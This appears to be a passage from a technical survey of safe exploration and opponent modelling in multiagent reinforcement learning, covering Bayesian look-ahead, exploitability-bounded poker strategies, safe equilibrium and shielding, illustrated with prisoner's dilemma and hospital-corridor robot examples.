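Carmel and Markovitch tested their methods in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems* (1997), their model-based learner did better than non-adaptive agents and ordinary reinforcement learners, and adding exploration improved it significantly. Their 1998 look-ahead method outperformed other ways of exploring in the same game.

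Albrecht and colleagues note that planning over types explores by itself in this way only if the partner's true type is on the list. Suppose the learner has listed only tit-for-tat and the unconditional cooperator, but the partner is a grim trigger. The learner runs the test just described, expecting to lose at most 0.7 points. It cooperates in the third round to restore mutual cooperation, gets nothing, and ends with about 12 points instead of 30.

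### When the game is unknown too

Carmel and Markovitch's learner knows the payoffs and is unsure only about its opponent. The method of Chalkiadakis and Boutilier handles both kinds of uncertainty at once. Their learner's belief state b has four parts: a probability distribution over possible games, meaning rewards and transition probabilities; a distribution over the strategies the others may be using; the current state; and as much of the history as it needs to predict the others. After each step it updates the first distribution using the reward and the new state, and the second using the others' actions, both by Bayes' rule. The value of an action is then

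Q(aᵢ, b) = Σ P(aⱼ | b) P(s′ | a, b) P(r | a, b) [r + γV(b′)],

where the sum runs over the other agent's actions, the next states and the possible rewards, a is the joint action, b′ is the belief state after the learner has seen all three, and V(b′) is the value of the best action there. An action can score well because it pays now or because it leads to a better-informed belief state. It scores badly if the strategies the learner considers likely would punish it.

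This equation can be solved exactly only in tiny problems, because larger ones have too many belief states. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier offer two approximations. The first looks one step ahead, to every belief state the learner could reach with its next action, and values each one as if the learner's beliefs would then stay fixed. For each possible combination of game and strategy, it computes the return of each action for a learner that knows the combination. It then averages each action's returns across the combinations and picks the action with the highest average.

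This overstates the value of waiting. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the approximation includes gains from soon exploiting the unconditional cooperator, even though a learner that keeps cooperating never finds out which partner it has. With γ = 0.9, a learner using the approximation would defect only if q were below about 0.19. For q between 0.19 and 0.56, it would never make the probe that the exact calculation recommends.

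The second approximation, which builds on Dearden and colleagues' work, samples a few possible games, solves each one and adds a bonus to each action's average value. Let Q₁ and Q₂ be the estimated values of the best and second-best actions, and suppose the learner discovered that some action's true value was v. Its gain would be

- Q₂ − v, if the action is the one that looked best and v is below Q₂
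- v − Q₁, if it is any other action and v is above Q₁
- 0 otherwise, because the learner would not change its choice.

The bonus is the average gain over the sampled games. If waiting is worth 6 for certain, and entering the corridor is worth either 1 or 9 with equal probability, entering has an average value of 5. It would gain the robot 3 over waiting if it turned out to be worth 9 and nothing if it turned out to be worth 1, so the bonus is 1.5. The total of 6.5 beats waiting, so the robot enters. The bonus assumes that one attempt reveals the true value, which Chalkiadakis and Boutilier concede is far from true. It also leaves out what an action might reveal about the partner's strategy, which matters more for probing. This is because the sampled games differ in their rewards and transitions, but the learner solves each of them against its averaged beliefs about the partner.

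### The penalty game

Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested both approximations on a game in which two agents receive the same payoff:

| | a₀ | a₁ | a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | 10 | 0 | k |
| b₁ | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| b₂ | k | 0 | 10 |

The agents do best if they both aim for the same 10, but if they aim for different ones, both receive the penalty k, which is negative. The middle cell is a safe equilibrium with a much lower reward. In the experiments, the rewards were random, and the agents had to learn their averages, which are the numbers given here. Two copies of the same algorithm played each other, with 30 runs per setting.

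Chalkiadakis and Boutilier compared their two Bayesian methods with three algorithms that explore optimistically to push agents towards the best equilibrium, and with WoLF-PHC, a general method that learns quickly when losing and slowly when winning. With k = −20 and a discount factor of 0.95, the optimistic algorithms reached a best equilibrium in nearly every run, but they incurred so many penalties on the way that both Bayesian methods accumulated significantly more discounted reward. Over 30 runs, the bonus method reached a best equilibrium in 25, the safe equilibrium in 1 and no equilibrium in 4. One-step look-ahead reached a best equilibrium in 14 and the safe equilibrium in 16.

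The Bayesian methods did not always perform best. When the discount factor was 0.75, WoLF-PHC earned more than the bonus method. WoLF-PHC found a best equilibrium in every run, while the bonus method reached the safe equilibrium in four runs and no equilibrium in five.

With k = −100, the Bayesian learners again earned much more than the others. Those that started with good information about the possible rewards did best, but they settled on the safe cell in 22 runs with one-step look-ahead and 23 with the bonus. That may have been too cautious. If two agents knew the payoffs and each picked at random between its two risky actions until they matched, their expected return would be about 95 at a discount factor of 0.95, compared with 40 for the safe cell.

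A second test, "Opt In or Out", added states. The first agent can opt out for a safe payoff of 6, or opt in, after which both agents earn 10 if their next actions match and lose 10 if they don't. Each action has the opposite effect with a small probability. When this noise is 5 per cent, two well-coordinated agents average 8.1 after opting in, so opting in is better. At about 11 per cent, they average close to 6 and the choice hardly matters. The table shows how many of the 30 runs ended in the optimal policy at the lower noise level.

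| Method | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian bonus | 18 | 15 |
| WoLF-PHC | 1 | 17 |

At the higher noise level, WoLF-PHC agents always opted out. Agents using the bonus method opted in on 10 runs with a discount factor of 0.99 and on 13 with a discount factor of 0.75. They had learned to coordinate even in the runs where they opted out.

In a third game, the agents had to coordinate on an unrewarded action several times in a row to reach a payoff of 10, but could take a payoff of 2 at any point instead. The bonus method learned the optimal policy in only 7 of 30 runs with a discount factor of 0.99, and in 3 of 30 with 0.75. WoLF-PHC rarely reached the state with the payoff of 10.

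These experiments support weighing the expected losses from exploration, but they hardly test whether an agent should also weigh its partner's reaction. All the Bayesian agents modelled their partner by fictitious play, which assumes fixed action probabilities, so they could not represent a grim trigger or expect to provoke one. In the penalty game, such an agent also expects to learn equally much about its partner from every action, so it mainly weighs the chance of discovering better rewards. Because both agents always receive the same payoff, an agent that protects its own return also protects its partner's.

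### Optimistic exploration

The optimistic algorithms in the penalty game treat an untried action as if it were as good as the evidence allows, a principle that works well for lone learners. A common version adds a bonus of β/√N(s, a) to the estimated value of action a in state s, where N(s, a) is the number of times the learner has tried the action there and β sets the strength of the bonus. The learner then either finds that the action is good or collects evidence that it isn't. With several agents, the optimism extends to the partner, so an agent in the penalty game keeps playing a₀ on the assumption that its partner will play b₀. It does this even if the partner has shown no sign of playing b₀, because persistence may eventually lead the partner to switch. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier object that such methods pursue the best equilibrium without regard to the penalties along the way.

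In a zero-sum game, it makes no sense to assume that an untried outcome will be good for both players. Loftin, Saha and colleagues (2021) showed this with a small example in *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*. Two players can each cooperate or defect. If only one defects, it wins 0.5 from the other, and if both defect, neither wins anything. The learning algorithm, which controls both players during training, has no data yet on what happens when both cooperate. An optimistic algorithm assumes that each would get 1, so it tries this outcome. But one player's gain is the other's loss, so whatever the true payoff, at least one of them would do better by defecting. Finding out the payoff therefore cannot change how either should play.

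Loftin and colleagues then measured the wasted exploration in a larger game. One player chooses among many tasks, each of which requires crossing a 20 × 20 grid by moving right 19 times in a row. In all but one of the tasks, the opponent can end the game at once in a tie, so learning to solve these decoys gains nothing. Optimistic algorithms still tried to solve them because they plan as if the opponent will let the player finish, and the experience they needed grew roughly in proportion to the number of decoys.

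Their own algorithms stay optimistic about unknown payoffs, but each player plans against the strongest opponent strategy found so far. These algorithms learned faster with 50 decoys than the optimistic algorithms did with 10, and also did better in randomly generated games with no deliberate decoys. This saves training time but does not protect an opponent, because both players are policies of the same learning algorithm and nobody outside the game has anything at stake.

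Other work directs exploration towards whatever the learner knows least about. In *Centralized Model and Exploration Policy for Multi-Agent RL*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a team with a shared model of its environment and a separate policy that sought out situations where the model was uncertain. Their algorithm needed up to twenty times less experience in three cooperative communication tasks. However, the uncertainty was about the environment, and one central learner trained the whole team. The same rule would work badly for learning about a stranger's robot. If A has never pushed in, B's response to a push is what A knows least about, so the rule would make A push in because it couldn't predict the response.

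### How far ahead an agent can look

Full look-ahead avoids these mistakes, but the computation it needs grows exponentially. Two robots that can each go or yield have four joint actions per meeting, so there are about a million possible sequences over ten meetings and about a trillion over twenty. With four robots, there are about a trillion over just ten meetings. The approximations need much less computation. One-step look-ahead took half a millisecond per decision in Chalkiadakis and Boutilier's repeated games, and up to 25 times as long as the bonus method. The bonus method took 8 to 24 times as long as WoLF-PHC in the games with several states.

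The usual shortcut is to stop at a fixed depth. How much this loses depends on when the partner reacts. A grim trigger punishes in the next round, so in the prisoner's dilemma above, a look-ahead of two rounds gives the right threshold of 0.56. With a look-ahead of one round, defecting looks best whatever q is. Similarly, a robot that looks only five meetings ahead would miss the retaliation of a partner that tolerates five pushes first. Too short a horizon can also make a harmless probe look pointless if the information becomes useful only later. Albrecht and colleagues therefore suggest that an agent with limited look-ahead may still need a separate exploration rule. They also mention methods that sample possible futures instead of listing them all, though a sample can easily miss a rare and disastrous reaction.

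More computing power would not supply the starting probabilities. Albrecht and colleagues found that an agent's prior beliefs about types can significantly affect its long-run payoffs, and that the size of the effect depends on how far ahead it plans. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best choice depends on q, and the learner cannot improve its estimate of q by cooperating. If it believes that 40 per cent of partners are grim triggers and the true figure is 80 per cent, it will defect expecting a return of 35.6 but get 21.2 on average, when it could have had 30. The learner also has to know which features of the past its partner responds to before it can assign such probabilities. Albrecht and Stone list this as a separate open problem, closely related to safe exploration. Existing methods assume the relevant features are known, include every possible feature, or search through all the combinations.

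Predicting a partner is harder when the partner is calculating too. *A Bayesian Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* describes Foster and Young's 2001 proof that in some very simple games, rational players can never learn to predict each other well, whatever their prior beliefs and however far ahead they plan. When a player acts on a prediction, its opponent can see the move and may change its own next move in response, making the prediction wrong.

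### Why a correct calculation is not a safety limit

Even with the right list of partners, the right q and unlimited computing power, the learner in the prisoner's dilemma should defect when its partner is equally likely to be an unconditional cooperator or a grim trigger, because defecting raises its expected return from 30 to 32. The partner would have earned 30 from continued cooperation. Now an unconditional cooperator gets 0 and a grim trigger gets 9, an average of 4.5. Over a hundred such partners, the expected totals are a gain of 200 points for the learner and a loss of 2,550 for the partners. About fifty of the partnerships end in permanent mutual defection, and in the other fifty the learner exploits its partner indefinitely.

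The calculation is correct for a learner that maximises its own return, because value of information measures a probe only by its effect on that return. A designer could instead have the learner maximise the sum of both payoffs. It would then never defect in this game, because mutual cooperation has the highest total. But the designer would have to know the partner's payoffs, and the sum would still leave out anyone who is not playing, such as the nurse in the corridor.

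An alternative is to forbid any probe with more than, say, a 5 per cent chance of causing permanent breakdown. No gain to the learner could override this limit. But the learner could not defect until it was at least 95 per cent sure that its partner was not a grim trigger, and it can never become surer by cooperating alone. A minimum on the learner's own return would not have stopped the probe, because the learner gets 14 even against a grim trigger, which is more than its maximin value of 10.

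## Guaranteeing a minimum payoff while exploiting a model

A learner that plays a best response to its model can lose heavily if the model is wrong, while one that plays its maximin strategy gains nothing from having a model. Limiting the learner's losses lets it exploit the model without risking as much as a best response would. Most research on such limits concerns two-player zero-sum games, such as poker between two people, where each player wins what the other loses. In these games, every Nash equilibrium strategy is also a maximin strategy, and all of them guarantee the same expected payoff, the value of the game, v. A learner that departs from equilibrium to earn more than v against a weak opponent usually risks earning less than v against a strong one.

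The exploitability of a strategy σ measures how far below:

exploitability(σ) = v − min u(σ, τ),

where u is the learner's expected payoff and the minimum runs over all the opponent's strategies τ. A strategy is ε-safe if its exploitability is at most ε. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced ε-safe strategies for learners that may meet opponents too complex to model, including other learners.

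### What a small risk buys

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, playing each action a third of the time guarantees an expected payoff of 0, the value of the game. Suppose the learner's model predicts that the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game. If the learner plays paper with probability q and otherwise chooses uniformly, it gains 0.25q per game on average when the model is right. But it loses an average of q per game to an opponent that always plays scissors. If the learner may risk an expected loss of at most ε = 0.1 per game, q can be at most 0.1, which limits the expected gain to 0.025.

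Simple mixing leaves part of the loss budget unused, because the mixed strategy loses 0.1 to constant scissors but nothing to constant paper. If the learner instead shifts probability directly from scissors to paper, it can lose 0.1 to either opponent, but its gain doubles.

| Learner's rock, paper, scissors | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0 | 0 |
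| 0.300, 0.400, 0.300 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| 0.333, 0.433, 0.233 | 0.050 | 0.1 |
| 0.333, 0.667, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.250 | 1 |

The last row shows the best response to the model. The strategy in the row above it earns two thirds as much with a third of the risk.

### An allowance that changes with results

With a fixed ε, an opponent that has worked out the learner's strategy can win ε in every game for as long as they play. McCracken and Bowling therefore update the allowance after each game:

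ε(t+1) = ε(t) + f(t+1) + V(t) − v.

Here V(t) is the expected payoff of the learner's strategy against the action the opponent took. It is calculated from the learner's action probabilities, not the action the learner drew, so a lucky draw does not raise the allowance. The function f is a positive top-up whose average shrinks to zero over time. In rock-paper-scissors, McCracken and Bowling used f(t) = 1/t and started with ε(1) = 1.

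With an allowance of 1, the learner can play anything in the first game. Suppose it plays paper. If the opponent plays scissors, the allowance falls to 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. If the opponent plays rock, it rises to 2.5, and the learner can again play anything.

The learner's expected loss in a game never exceeds its current allowance, so the allowance never falls below zero. The learner's total expected loss therefore cannot exceed the sum of the top-ups so far, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, or about 7.5 points over 1,000 games. The average loss per game shrinks towards zero.

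McCracken and Bowling tested this rule on 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition. Each program in turn supplied the recommendations for a learner with the changing allowance, which then played 1,000 games against each of the other entrants, including one that played at random. These are the average total scores for three of the programs:

| Program | Original | With the allowance |
|---|---|---|
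| Iocaine Powder (the strongest) | 4,123 | 4,116 |
| RussRocker4 | 1,583 | 2,731 |
| Peterbot (the weakest) | −19,674 | 101 |

Fifteen programs improved significantly, and none did significantly worse overall. RussRocker4's loss to Iocaine Powder fell from 519 points to 14. A standard regret-minimising algorithm, which could only mix uniform play with the program's recommendation, also helped the weak programs but significantly lowered the scores of five stronger ones.

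The allowance hurt results in two individual matches. In one, a program's winnings against Peterbot fell from 803 to 279. McCracken and Bowling explain that even slightly different moves can trigger a different style of play in an opponent. The allowance limits how far a learner's payoff falls below v, but it does not ensure that the learner keeps winning as much from an opponent. McCracken and Bowling also point out that their guarantee no longer holds when actions affect more than the immediate reward, for instance by changing the state of the game.

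### Risking only what the opponent has given away

The allowance lets the learner start by taking a risk before it has gained anything from the opponent's mistakes. In the method from *Safe opponent exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2012), the learner risks only what it has already gained from those mistakes. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) reports that Ganzfried and Sandholm first conjectured that a learner could not exploit an opponent without risking the value of the game, but later disproved this themselves.

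They call such mistakes gifts. An opponent's strategy is a gift if it is not a best response to one of the learner's equilibrium strategies. The learner can then earn more than v without taking any risk, simply by playing that equilibrium strategy. It keeps a running total k, starting at zero, and in a game without hidden information updates it after each round:

k ← k + V − v.

This is McCracken and Bowling's update without the top-up. In one version, the learner plays a best response to its model if that response's exploitability is at most k, and otherwise plays an equilibrium strategy.

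In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, the opponent cannot give a gift. The only equilibrium strategy is uniform play, and every action earns exactly 0 against it, so every action is a best response. Even if the opponent always plays rock, a learner that follows this rule must keep playing uniformly. If the rules let the opponent forfeit a point outright, a forfeit would be a gift. After one forfeit, k would be 1, and the learner could play paper for a whole game. If the opponent answered with scissors, k would return to zero and the learner would go back to uniform play, having lost nothing overall. McCracken and Bowling's learner can exploit constant rock straight away because it accepts a possible loss of 7.5 points over 1,000 games.

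Poker needs a more careful calculation because the learner sees only how the opponent played the cards it actually held. Jeary and Turrini describe a version of this calculation for games where players show their cards at the end. When the learner updates k, it assumes that the opponent would have done as much damage as possible in every situation that did not arise, so that it doesn't count gifts it may not have received.

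The method also needs an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini replace v with the worst-case payoff of the learner's starting strategy. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) similarly argues that the traditional standard is too strict, since the starting strategy may be exploitable. Both changes make the methods usable in more games, but a learner with a poor starting strategy gets an equally poor guarantee.

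### Hedging against errors in the model

Finding the best ε-safe strategy directly is feasible in rock-paper-scissors but not in poker. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) presents a method that scales to larger games. The learner solves a modified game in which the opponent must follow the model with probability p and may otherwise do anything. The learner's equilibrium strategy in this game is called a restricted Nash response. It ranges from an ordinary equilibrium strategy at p = 0 to a best response to the model at p = 1.

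For the opponent who favours rock, the response is uniform play if p is below two thirds. If p is between two thirds and eight ninths, the response is one third rock and two thirds paper, and above that it is always paper. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response without also being more exploitable. A designer can therefore raise p until the response is as exploitable as they will accept.

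They tested the method in two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker with about 10¹⁸ game states, which they reduced to about 6 billion by treating similar hands as identical. They typically built each model from five million observed hands. The table shows the results of responses to A60, a very weak program, in thousandths of a small bet per hand. On this scale, a player that always folds loses 750.

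| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against eight programs | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to the model of A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted Nash response | 582 | 78 | −45 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | 93 | 56 | 0 |

Johanson and colleagues set p so that this response's exploitability was close to 100. It still won six times as much from A60 as the near-equilibrium strategy did. The best response won far more from A60 but lost to all seven other programs.

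Preparing for an opponent that counters perfectly may be too cautious. Ganzfried and Sun (2016) argue in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* that a learner with a fairly reliable model should worry more about small errors in it, and they prove that such errors do limited damage. In rock-paper-scissors, if every predicted probability is within 0.01 of the truth, the payoff of any strategy is within 0.03 of the prediction. A learner can rely on this result only if it knows that its errors are small, and an opponent that deliberately changes its play can make them large.

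Using a single p also means trusting every part of the model equally, although the learner may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) demonstrated the problem with a slightly over-aggressive poker program. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, raising p made the response both more exploitable and less successful against the program. Even with a million games, responses computed with high values of p fitted chance patterns in the data. Records of the program playing against itself were useless, because in those games it never reached many of the situations the response would lead it into.

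Their data-biased response gives each information set its own p. An information set is a group of game states that look the same to the player about to act. If the learner has seen the opponent act n times in information set I, one version uses

p(I) = p_max · n / (n + 1).

With p_max = 1, the learner gives the model no weight where it has no observations, and prepares for the worst case there. It gives the model a weight of one half after one observation and nine tenths after nine. A similar version raises p linearly over the first ten observations. With as few as 100 observed games, it gained very little but, with p_max below 1, became only marginally more exploitable. It could also learn from the program's games against itself.

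### Checking each strategy before playing it

The value of p affects exploitability only indirectly, so a designer who sets p in advance does not know how much risk the response will carry. Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published a method in July that measures the risk of each new strategy before the learner plays it. They call it budget-constrained confidence-scheduled restricted responses, or CS-RNR. It starts from an equilibrium strategy and works as follows:

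1. **Count.** Group similar situations together and count the opponent's actions in each group. For each action's frequency, maintain a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals that stays valid however often the learner looks at it. Checking ordinary confidence intervals after every hand would eventually produce a false alarm. Here, the chance of any false alarm against an unchanging opponent is at most 5 per cent over the whole match, under some simplifying assumptions about the counts.
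2. **Detect.** Flag an action only if its whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from its equilibrium frequency.
3. **Model.** Assume the smallest deviation that the interval allows. If an opponent should raise 10 per cent of the time and the interval runs from 25 to 45 per cent, the model raises 15 percentage points more often than the equilibrium strategy.
4. **Respond.** Compute a restricted response to this model for a chosen p.
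5. **Check.** Search the complete game tree for the opponent strategy that does most damage to the response. This gives its exploitability, B.
6. **Play or discard.** Play the response only if B is within the budget. Otherwise, try a lower p.

The learner repeats steps 2 to 6 at a few fixed points in the match. Li and Huang tested this method in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards and two betting rounds, against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and the rest deviated slightly from equilibrium throughout the game. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. Gains in the table are averages over the last fifth of the match.

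| Method | Gain per hand | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Fixed mixture | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |
| Restricted response, p always 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | no check |

The binary gate plays equilibrium but probes suspected weaknesses in a tenth of its hands. It switches to a full best response only after winnings from those probes confirm a profit. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. Against three opponents, the gate never gathered enough evidence to switch, and it lost money on its probes throughout the match.

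The fixed mixture uses the same model as CS-RNR and plays a best response to it half the time and an equilibrium strategy the other half. It gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability was up to 13.6 times the budget. This is the same kind of waste as in rock-paper-scissors, only much larger, because a best response to an opponent close to equilibrium turns tiny differences between actions into extreme choices.

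The check accounts for less than half of the improvement over the gate. A restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 earned over 90 per cent as much as CS-RNR. It also stayed within the budget, but nothing enforced this, and in a smaller test a fixed p of 0.7 exceeded the budget by 65 per cent.

### Why a wrong model cannot breach the bound

By the definition of B, no opponent can win more on average than its own value of the game plus B against the response. In a zero-sum game, the learner loses what the opponent wins, so the learner's expected payoff is at least v − B. This bound does not depend on the model, so a wrong model may lead the learner to choose a poor response but cannot push its expected payoff below v − B. In the rock-paper-scissors example, if the opponent favours scissors rather than rock, the strategy with exploitability 0.1 loses 0.025 per game on average instead of gaining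 0.05. No opponent can make it lose more than 0.1 per game on average.

The bound also holds against an opponent that adapts or knows the learner's strategy in advance. *Balancing Safety and Exploitability in Opponent Modeling* gives a weaker guarantee. Its method plans for a set of strategies likely to contain the opponent's real one, so the payoff stays above the minimax value only with high probability.

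Li and Huang audited CS-RNR against three opponents designed to defeat it. The first played a best response to the learner's current strategy in every hand. The second pretended to have a weakness and then punished the learner for exploiting it. The third played an equilibrium strategy for 400 hands before deviating. Over 36,000 hands in three games, the learner's expected loss never exceeded the certified bound by more than the numerical tolerance of 0.005 chips. In Leduc, CS-RNR lost 0.009 chips per hand to the pretender, while the same system without a budget lost 1.25. Since the bound follows from the definition of B, the audit mainly shows that the program computes B correctly and plays the strategy it has checked.

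The budget applies to each hand separately, so earlier losses don't reduce it. At 0.15 chips per hand, an opponent could in principle win 120 chips over 800 hands without exceeding the budget. McCracken and Bowling's allowance prevents this steady loss by shrinking after bad results.

The method's practical weakness is slow detection. Li and Huang estimate that it takes around a thousand observations to confirm that an opponent takes some action 28 per cent of the time instead of 10, but a match of 800 hands supplies between 40 and 155 for each group of situations. With a detector suited to longer matches, the learner found something to exploit in the following numbers of the twelve opponents that deviated only slightly:

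| Hands played | Leduc | Leduc with five ranks instead of three |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1 | 0 |
| 2,400 | 5 | 1 |
| 5,000 | 7 | 4 |

Large mistakes can also go undetected if they are rare. In the five-rank game, three opponents made large mistakes in one uncommon situation, and a best response would have earned at least 1.3 chips per hand from each. CS-RNR earned nothing from them in 800 hands. Two delivery robots that meet five times a day would take more than five months to meet 800 times.

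### Falling back when no model fits

Chakraborty and Stone's algorithm, Convergence with Model Learning and Safety, works in any repeated game with any number of players, whether or not the payoffs sum to zero. It needs an upper limit K on the other agents' memory, measured in rounds. It first tests whether the others are running the same algorithm, in which case they all settle on a Nash equilibrium. If not, it does the following in each round:

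1. Update a separate count-based model of the others for every memory length from 0 to K + 1.
2. Compare each model with the next longer one. Choose the shortest memory length beyond which longer models no longer predict anything noticeably different.
3. Treat the recent joint actions as the state of the environment, and use reinforcement learning to explore it and find the best policy.
4. If no memory length passes the comparison, play the maximin strategy.

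Chakraborty and Stone give an example of an opponent that remembers one round and takes action a with probability 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 or 0.7, depending on what both players did last. A model without memory has to predict the same probability every time. Predicting 0.45 keeps its largest error as small as possible, but it is still off by 0.25 when the true probability is 0.2 or 0.7. With enough data, comparing it with a model that includes the last round therefore shows that memory matters.

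"Noticeably different" depends on how often the learner has seen the longer sequence at which the two models disagree most. After n occurrences, the models may differ by up to

√[(2/n) ln(4/ρ)],

where ρ is the accepted chance of error. With ρ = 0.01, this tolerance is 0.35 after 100 occurrences and 0.11 after 1,000. With little data, every model passes, so the learner begins by treating the others as if they had no memory. It can reject all the memory lengths only after seeing some sequence of K + 1 joint actions at least twelve times, so the maximin fallback may come late.

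Chakraborty and Stone tested the algorithm in a three-player prisoner's dilemma with K = 10. The other two players defected whenever the learner had defected in any of the last five rounds. The learner identified their memory length after about 2,000 rounds and played almost optimally after 16,000. When the others acted at random half the time, this took about 30,000 rounds. An earlier algorithm first had to try every sequence of ten joint actions, of which there are about a billion. Chakraborty and Stone did not report an experiment on the maximin fallback.

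CS-RNR bounds the expected loss in every poker hand, while Convergence with Model Learning and Safety guarantees only that play will eventually approach maximin if no model fits. This second guarantee does not cap losses during exploration, and it assumes that no opponent is unforgiving.

### Large games and bad luck

CS-RNR needs a complete search for the opponent's most damaging strategy. This takes three milliseconds in Leduc but is infeasible in two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, which has 10¹⁶¹ decision points according to Jeary and Turrini. Li and Huang leave a reliable approximate check for future work. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes an algorithm that computes robust responses in large games without solving them completely. The algorithm searches a few moves ahead and then lets each player choose from a short list of strategies for the rest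 of the game. The opponent model supplies the modelled opponent's strategy on that list, so the learner can exploit mistakes the opponent makes beyond the search depth. In poker and battleship, this more than doubled the payoff against opponents who made such mistakes.

All these bounds concern expected payoffs, and actual results can be much worse. Johanson and Bowling put the standard deviation of limit hold'em at about six bets per game. A player that exactly breaks even in expectation will therefore be more than 190 bets behind after 1,000 games about one time in six. A poker player with enough money can keep playing until its average result is close to the expected payoff, but a robot that has hit someone cannot make up for it with later safe trips.

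### When the players' interests are not opposed

Outside two-player zero-sum games, a strict minimum payoff can itself cause harm. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation earns each player 3 per round and a lone cooperator earns 0. The learner's maximin value is 1, and only defection guarantees it. If the learner may risk only what its partner has already given it, it must defect in the first round. Against a grim trigger it earns 5 in that round, enough to risk several rounds of cooperation, but by then the partner has stopped cooperating. Over 100 rounds, the learner earns at most 104 points instead of 300, without breaching its limit. An initial allowance of 1 point would have let it cooperate in the first round.

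Maximin play assumes that the others want to hurt the learner, which is rarely true of another delivery robot. Ganzfried and Sun note that equilibrium play is no substitute, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees nothing in these games if the others follow a different equilibrium or none. In *Safe Equilibrium*, Ganzfried (2022) proposes a compromise. The learner assumes that the other player minimises the learner's payoff with probability ε and otherwise plays a best response, and the learner plays a best response to that mixture. Here ε is a probability, not an amount the learner may lose.

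Ganzfried's example is a game of Chicken in which each driver gets −10 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves 90 per cent of the time. Going straight is better than swerving only if the other driver goes straight less than 10 per cent of the time. So the learner should always swerve if ε is above 0.1, and can keep to the mixed equilibrium if ε is below 0.1. With the milder payoffs of the hospital corridor, the threshold is one third.

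A safe equilibrium does not cap the learner's loss. With ε at 0.05, the learner still goes straight a tenth of the time. Against a driver who never swerves, it therefore loses 1.9 on average, whereas always swerving would limit the loss to 1. In *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, Damer and Gini combine the learner's confidence in a prediction with a separate safety margin that limits how far its guaranteed payoff may fall, but their method covers only two players.

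Ganzfried extends safe equilibrium to any number of players by giving each opponent its own probability of being hostile. He proves that a solution always exists, but that finding one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, for which no fast general method is known. The definition assumes that each hostile player acts alone to minimise the learner's payoff, so the solution does not prepare the learner for hostile players that coordinate. If the learner has a model of each player, the same idea generalises the restricted Nash response. Jeary and Turrini suggest extending their approach to games with more players by using the worst-case payoff of the learner's starting strategy as the guaranteed minimum, since nobody knows which strategy counts as optimal in those games.

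These limits protect only the learner. In poker, the aim is to take the opponent's chips, but in the corridor the other robot's losses matter to the hospital. If robot A may fall 0.1 below its maximin value of 2 per meeting, it can push in at one meeting in twenty instead of always yielding. Against a B that always yields, this raises A's average payoff from 6 to 6.05 and lowers B's from 6 to 5.8. If B never yields again after the first push, A's payoff drops to about 2 per meeting, which is still within its limit. A's limit also does not account for harm to anyone else in the corridor.

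## Blocking unsafe joint actions during training

A shield blocks any action that could lead to a forbidden state, both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced the method for a single learner, describes two versions. A preemptive shield gives the learner a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the learner choose any action and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

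### How a shield decides

A designer builds a shield from a safety specification, which defines what must never happen, and an abstract model of the environment, which includes only what affects safety. A program uses these to compute W, the largest set of states from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. W excludes the forbidden states and any state from which the agent can't guarantee avoiding them.

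What the agent can avoid depends on what the other agent might do. Let Âⱼ(s) be the assumed action set, meaning the actions of agent j that the shield protects against in state s. Agent i may take action aᵢ in state s only if

s′ ∈ W for every aⱼ in Âⱼ(s) and every s′ with T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) > 0.

In other words, every response in the assumed action set must lead back into W. It makes no difference how likely a transition is, only whether it is possible. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, find such a set by elimination:

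1. Start with all the states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove every state in which the agent has no allowed action.
3. Repeat step 2 until no more states drop out, because each removal can take away another state's last allowed action.

Suppose the hospital corridor has six cells, and A and B enter from opposite ends. At each step, both robots act at once, and each can go forward one cell, wait, or back up one cell. Robots in neighbouring cells have a gap of 1, and a gap of 0 or less means a collision. After going forward, A must wait one step before it can back up. It can always back out of its own end into an open lobby.

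If B may do anything, the elimination removes one state besides the collisions, the one where the gap is 1 and A has just gone forward. The best A can do there is stop, and B may drive into it. Every other state has a safe action. A may therefore go forward only if the gap will still be at least 2 after B also comes forward, so the gap must start at 4 or more. A check that looked only one step ahead would let A go forward at a gap of 3, which could leave it one cell from an oncoming B with no time to reverse.

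The table shows what A may do from a standstill under two assumed action sets.

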